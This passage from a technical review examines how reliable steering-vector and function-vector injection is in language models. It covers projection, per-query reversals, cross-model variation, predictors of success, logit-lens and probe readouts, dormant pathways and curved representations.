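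These gains came mostly from training towards the intended effect. To protect other tasks directly, one could add a second term to the loss that Kang and colleagues used:

*L*′(*v*) = *L*(*v*) + μ · (average KL on unrelated prompts)

A larger μ would protect the unrelated prompts more and probably weaken the relation.

Projection instead removes the overlap after the vector has been found. In the earlier example, we can subtract the part of the antonym vector that lies along the translation direction:

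*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*w*)*w* = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Because *w*·*v*′ = 0, injecting *v*′ leaves the translation signal at 2.2 before any rescaling. But *v*′ moves the hidden state only 0.64 times as far along the original antonym direction as *v* does. To restore the full effect, we would have to multiply *v*′ by 1.56, making it 25% longer than *v*.

In general, projection keeps a share 1 − *c*² of the effect along the original direction. For OpenFlamingo's "above" and "below", which have a similarity *c* of 0.94, this is only 12%. Restoring the full effect would take a vector almost three times as long as the original, which brings back the problem of excessive strength. The shared part may also be necessary, for example to make the model name another object in the picture, so removing it could stop the vector from working at all. For Qwen3-VL's "above" and "below", whose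 similarity is 0.01, projection would keep almost all of the effect, but there would be almost no overlap to remove.

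## Can a failed injection be foreseen or detected?

An operator could tolerate a vector that fails on one query in five if they could tell which queries those were. Measurements of the relation, the model or the vector might predict a failure before the injection, and the hidden states of the injected run might reveal one afterwards. Most published results are averages over many queries, so they don't show which queries fail and can hide how often an injection does harm.

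### Reversals behind a positive average

To see the effect on one query, take the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, and call this the margin *m*. The model prefers the right answer when *m* is positive. The effect of an injection is then

Δ*m* = *m*(with injection) − *m*(without injection)

If Δ*m* is negative, the injection has pushed the model the wrong way. The table gives invented numbers for five antonym queries and two vectors.

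| Query | Margin without injection | Change with vector A | Change with vector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | −0.8 | +1.0 | +4.0 |
| hot | −0.5 | +1.0 | +3.5 |
| rich | +0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| early | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| strong | −2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

Both vectors raise the margin by 1.0 on average, but vector A raises it on every query, while vector B lowers it on three of the five. Accuracy shows little of this harm. Vector B still raises the number of right answers from two to three, and of the three queries it makes worse, only "rich" goes from right to wrong. "Early" stays right by a smaller margin, and "strong" was already wrong.

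Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that such reversals are common for behavioural vectors. They tested two chat models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 40 datasets of two-choice questions, such as whether to take a small reward now or a larger one later. For each question, they injected the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured its effect as the slope of a straight line fitted to the margins. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. In some, the questions split into two clusters, and the vector pushed them in opposite directions.

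Part of the variation came from the dependence on answer labels described earlier, which also occurs with "Yes" and "No". Correcting a model's general preference for one letter wouldn't help, because that changes the starting margin, not how far the vector moves it. Antonym queries with one-word answers have no answer labels, so this bias can't affect them. But much of the variation in the behavioural data remained unexplained, and relation vectors could have their own biases, for example towards common words.

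Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven types of prompt for extracting behavioural vectors. All seven produced vectors with a positive average effect, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. No type clearly did better than the others, so rewriting the extraction prompts is unlikely to solve the problem in general.

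For relation vectors, the published accuracies give only an upper bound on how many right answers an injection turned wrong. In Nadaf's tests on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on antonyms rose from 46% to about 74%. About 26% of the answers were still wrong after the injection, and anywhere from none to all of those could have been right before it. The bound is much lower for bare queries, because the model gets only about 5% of them right before the injection, so they are a poor test for this kind of harm. Nadaf acknowledges that his averages are compatible with many reversals on individual inputs.

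### The same method in 36 models

Success also varies between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 open models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation to and from English for French, Spanish, German and Italian. They compared each model's accuracy with an injected vector and no examples to its accuracy with five worked examples. The table shows the share of model-task combinations in which the vector reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

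| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best number of heads and strength | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With settings close to those that Todd and colleagues used, function vectors did nearly as well as the examples in only 20% of the combinations. Even that figure is favourable, because it uses the best layer for each combination. The wider search also tried eight numbers of heads and eight strengths, for a total of 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model, and tested each setting on 50 word pairs. Some of the rise from 20% to 52% is probably due to luck in picking the best of so many settings.

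On the other hand, eight of the 11 tasks are translation, and translating out of English was especially hard to induce in many models. A set of tasks with more relations like "capital of" might have given better figures, as Nadaf's results suggest. Four of his tasks (antonyms, capitals, past tenses and English to Spanish) also appear in the larger study. By his published averages, the vectors reached at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in 21 of the 24 combinations of these tasks with his six models. But his prompts name the relation in words, and he also reports results at the best layer and strength, so an operator should expect results between the two studies' figures.

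Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' number of layers and heads, hidden state size, vocabulary size, type of attention and several other properties, but found no pattern that explained the differences. An operator therefore can't tell from a model's specifications whether function vectors will work in it. The models also differed in their training data and methods, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

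Function vectors worked better on average in models that were trained further after pretraining, such as by instruction tuning, and Nadaf found the same in all three of his model families. Task vectors, however, worked worse in such models. All seven models with at least 13 billion parameters responded reasonably well to task vectors.

The study also weakens the evidence that relations are localised. In a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for capitals had no real effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. In GPT-J, ten heads were enough for most tasks. A researcher who tried only ten heads would wrongly conclude that the Mistral model can't be steered towards capitals.

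### Predicting success from accuracy

The easiest way to predict whether an injection will work is to measure the model's accuracy without it. Across 12 tasks, Nadaf found that accuracy without examples correlates with accuracy under injection, with coefficients from 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model. He takes this as a sign that vectors redirect abilities the model already has rather than teach it new ones.

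The correlation between starting accuracy and accuracy under injection is less useful than it looks, because accuracy under injection includes answers the model would have got right anyway. The correlation would have been 1 if the injections had done nothing. An operator wants to know how much an injection will add, and starting accuracy can be a poor guide to that. In the base Llama model, injection raises accuracy from 8% to 66.5% for capitals, but only from 4% to 8.5% for categories (apple to fruit).

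Accuracy with worked examples separates these two cases much better. With five examples, the base Llama model scores 84% on capitals and 9% on categories. The base Gemma model scores 92% on categories with five examples and 90% with the vector. Over all 12 tasks in the base Llama model, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.92 between accuracy with five examples and accuracy with injection, compared with 0.87 for accuracy without examples. This makes sense, because an extracted vector has little to reproduce if the examples don't work. But success with examples doesn't guarantee success with a vector. On writing words in capital letters, the same Llama model scores 86% with five examples and only 41% with the vector.

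Results from one model may also help predict results in another. In the behavioural data, datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be easy in Qwen 1.5, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that success depends mostly on the dataset and less on the model. However, the evidence comes from only two models. For relations, the categories task is a clear counterexample, with 8.5% in one model and 90% in another of about the same size.

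### Predicting success from the vector's ingredients

A different kind of prediction looks at the differences that go into a vector before anyone injects it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, Braun did this for 36 of the behavioural datasets in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. He gave the model each question twice, once followed by the desired answer and once by the other answer. Let *d*ᵢ be the difference between the two hidden states for question *i*. The steering vector *v* is the mean of the differences over 250 questions, and the agreement among them is

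agreement = mean of cos(*d*ᵢ, *v*)

If all the differences point the same way, the agreement is 1. If 60 of 100 differences are (1, 0) and the other 40 are (−1, 0), the mean is (0.2, 0) and the agreement is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The vector still points the same way as the majority, so an average over all the questions might look acceptable, even though 40 of them need a push in the opposite direction.

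If every difference has length 1 and the average cosine similarity between two of them is *c*, then the length of *v* and the agreement are both about √*c*. An average similarity of 0.25 between questions therefore gives an agreement of 0.5. If 250 differences had completely unrelated directions, the agreement would be about 0.06 rather than 0, because each difference is part of the mean.

Braun tested each vector on 500 other questions and recorded the share with a negative Δ*m*. Datasets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals. He also projected the hidden states onto the line between the average state for the desired answer and the average state for the other one. A state's position on this line is

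κ = 2(*h* − *μ*)·*v* / ‖*v*‖²

where *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages, so κ is 1 at the desired average and −1 at the other. Steering was more reliable when the two groups of states overlapped less along this line.

An operator could compute both measures before the first injection, because they need only the extraction data. They should be available for relations too. Nadaf, for example, ran the same 15 words with and without worked examples, which gives 15 differences per vector.

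For relations, however, high agreement could be misleading. Each of those 15 differences includes the change from a prompt without examples to a prompt with them. If this change dominates, the differences will be similar because of the prompt's layout, whatever they contain about the relation. Nadaf's data may show this effect. The task whose eight templates gave vectors closest to a single shared direction was spelling words backwards, and injection raised accuracy on it above 10% in only two of the six models. Using a baseline prompt with scrambled examples, instead of one with no examples, would make the measure fairer.

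### Similarity between finished vectors

Nadaf's other geometric result seems to contradict Braun's. He tested whether the cosine similarity between vectors from two templates predicts how well one template's vector works on the other. In each model, the task a vector belonged to explained between 40% and 59% of the variance in accuracy, and adding cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. An earlier study of his, with three tasks, had found a correlation of −0.57 between similarity and transfer, but with 12 tasks the correlations were between −0.20 and 0.13.

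Braun measured how much the individual differences scatter around their mean, while Nadaf compared means with each other. Two finished vectors can be similar because both average over the same mixture of conflicting differences, in which case both will work badly. They can also point in different directions and work equally well, as Braun and colleagues found for their seven prompt types. Comparing a new vector with one known to work is therefore a poor test of the new one.

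The length of the finished vector is also a poor predictor of how well it transfers (correlations between −0.09 and 0.13). Converting the vector into scores for words doesn't help either. Even for vectors that gave over 90% accuracy, the 50 words with the highest scores were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and on average no more than 3.5% of them were right answers for the task. An operator who relied on these lists would therefore throw away good vectors.

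All of these predictors apply to a whole task or dataset. They could help an operator choose which relations to control or decide whether to discard a vector, but they can't predict whether the injection will work for a single word such as "rich". An operator would need information from the run itself to judge that.

### Reading the answer from the hidden state

The simplest way to look inside a run is the logit lens. It takes the hidden state *h* at a middle layer, rescales it and multiplies it by the model's final matrix *W*, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

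scores = *W* · rescale(*h*)

If "Paris" is among the top scores at layer 20, the model has presumably found the answer by that layer. The logit lens does not average over other items, unlike the entity lens used to explain why some relations are linear.

Nadaf expected the logit lens to explain failed injections by showing that the answer was missing from the hidden states. He applied the lens to runs without injection in 72 combinations of task and model, and counted the answer as readable if its first token ranked in the top ten for more than 10% of the queries at some layer. He counted injection as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, a low threshold.

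| | Injection succeeds | Injection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

In ten combinations the vector worked although the lens could never read the answer, and in only three it failed although the lens could. In the base Llama model, the best vector for capitals gave 88% accuracy, while the lens found the capital for at most 5.6% of the queries. So an unreadable answer doesn't mean an injection will fail. Inferring success from a readable answer isn't much use either, since the table contains only four failures.

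The lens might miss an answer that a middle layer represents in a different form from the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this by adjusting *h* before the final matrix. Nadaf used a restricted version,

*T*(*h*) = (1 + *δ*) ⊙ *h* + *b*

which multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own factor and adds a constant, with values trained to bring *h* close to the final state. It made the answer readable in only one of 14 combinations (this part of the analysis counts 14 unreadable cases, not ten). But it can't mix the numbers with one another. If the middle layers store "Paris" along a rotated direction, this version would miss it and a full matrix might not.

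Nadaf therefore trained a probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, to predict the answer from the hidden state, and tested it on words not used in its training. As a control, he trained an identical probe on shuffled answers, which shows how well a probe can do by learning only which answers are common. The real probe beat the control by the required five percentage points in five of the ten combinations that the logit lens couldn't read. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, for example, it ranked a word's first letter in its top ten 91% of the time, against 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

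Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder he tried, but this test can't show anything for three of them, which are the colours of objects. The data contain only about eight colours, so a list of ten guesses can include them all, and the control probes scored 88% to 99% without learning which object has which colour. That leaves two cases, the first letter in the base Llama model and synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral.

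The probe also does poorly on relations where almost every word has its own answer. Its output layer starts untrained, so it is unlikely to predict a plural that never occurred in its training data. In the base Gemma model, it scored 0% on plurals and past tenses, although the logit lens could recover 80% of the plurals and 67% of the past tenses. A low score from this probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

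### Does an injection leave a trace?

The tests so far used runs without an injection, but Nadaf also applied the logit lens to injected runs to find out whether an injection is visible. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, injecting the vector for colours raised the share of answers readable with the lens from 1% to 92%. For the tasks whose answers the lens couldn't read in Llama and Gemma, injection made almost no difference. After the vector for capitals was injected into the base Llama model, the lens still found the answer for less than 8% of the queries at any layer.

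He suggests that the vector writes information about the answer into the hidden state in Mistral, but redirects attention or switches neurons on and off in Llama and Gemma. He warns that monitoring tools that translate hidden states into words could miss such injections.

The figure for Llama is hard to reconcile with how the logit lens works. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token. If injection makes the model answer "Paris" next in 88% of cases, "Paris" must appear in the lens reading there at least as often. A reading below 8% probably means that the capital wasn't the next token, or that the lens test checked for a different version of it. Nadaf accepts an answer anywhere in the first five tokens, so a model that writes a line break or "the city of" before "Paris" would pass his accuracy test and fail the lens test. Some of the invisible steering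 could therefore come from the two tests measuring different things. Reading the lens at the token just before the answer would show how much.

The contrast between families is also less clear than the examples suggest. In Mistral, too, the injection for capitals hardly changed what could be read with the lens. In the base Llama model, the size of the change correlated with accuracy at 0.84 across the 12 tasks, so the injections must have changed the readout on at least some of them. The difference between families may be due partly to the tasks.

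This last correlation, which ranges from 0.52 to 0.88 across the six models, might be useful in practice, because an injection has probably worked if the right answer becomes more readable afterward. But the operator has to know the right answer to check this, so they can use the check to test a vector on known examples but not to monitor it on new ones.

Detecting failures on new queries would require training a detector on injected runs labelled as successes or failures, then testing it on words and relations absent from its training data. The detector should also outperform simply flagging answers to which the model gives a low probability. Nadaf tested neither approach, and he advises relying on measured behaviour.

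### Pathways that are normally inactive

Makelov, Lange and Nanda, whose work Nadaf cites, showed that an intervention can act through "dormant pathways", disconnected from where the information appears to be. This may explain why a vector would work through something that no ordinary run reveals.

Suppose a toy model's hidden state at some layer has two numbers. The first is 1 in antonym prompts and −1 in synonym prompts, but it doesn't affect the later layers, because the model handles the relation elsewhere. The second is 0 in every ordinary prompt, but the later layers would produce antonyms if it rose above 1. A probe could read the relation perfectly from the first number. If we inject the vector (2, 2), the model gives antonyms, and the vector lies partly along the direction that the probe found, so it looks like the model's own representation of "antonym". However, only the vector's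 second number causes the antonyms, and the model never uses that number without an injection.

This risk mainly applies to trained vectors. An extracted vector, made by subtracting average states, can't contain a direction that never varies in the prompts it came from. In the toy model, subtracting the synonym average from the antonym average gives (2, 0), which has no effect. Training will make the second number nonzero if that lowers the loss, which could explain why Fu and colleagues' trained vector did so much better than worked examples. An extracted vector can still leave the normal range if the operator multiplies it by a large enough factor. Da Silva and colleagues tried factors of up to 64.

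A pathway that is inactive in the prompts someone examined may be active in others. For example, it may be inactive in lists of word pairs but constantly used in stories. This matters for reliability, even to an operator who only wants antonyms, because if ordinary text seldom activates a pathway, training has had little opportunity to make it behave consistently across inputs. One could check whether an injection relies on such a pathway by comparing the injected hidden state, direction by direction, with the range of values in a large and varied sample of text.

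### Compensation and curved representations

The rest of the model can also undo an injection. Suppose a vector adds 2.0 to the score for "poor", and a later layer responds to the unusual state by subtracting 0.5 on some queries and 2.5 on others. The injection then raises the score by 1.5 on the first group and lowers it by 0.5 on the second. Such compensation is plausible because models have spare capacity, such as the redundant neurons that Liu and colleagues found, but that evidence is about removing parts and doesn't show that later layers counteract an added vector. One could test for compensation by holding the outputs of the later layers at their values from the run without injection and checking whether the vector's direct effect is larger than its total effect.

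Braun favours a third explanation, that a single straight direction is too simple to capture how models represent many behaviours. The days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, show how this can produce reversals. If the days are equally spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday can be treated as a fixed vector. Adding it to Sunday, Monday or Tuesday moves the state forward around the circle, and adding it to Wednesday moves the state mostly outwards. Adding it to Thursday, Friday or Saturday moves the state back, because the circle runs the other way there. The seven steps from each day to the next average exactly zero.

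A function vector for "next item" can avoid this problem because it specifies the operation and later layers carry it out. This may be why the one Todd and colleagues extracted worked for both days of the week and months. The risk is greater for vectors that move the state directly from one item or attitude to another.

Curvature would explain why low agreement goes with unreliable steering, since the seven steps around the circle have an average similarity of −0.17. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* goes too far in naming curvature as the cause. Low agreement could equally come from a dataset that mixes several behaviours, each with its own straight direction, a possibility that Tan and colleagues raise. If the dataset is a mixture, sorting the questions into groups and extracting a vector for each should remove most of the reversals. If the representation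 is curved, smaller groups would help only to the extent that each covers a short stretch of the curve, and the operator would need a vector that changes with the input.
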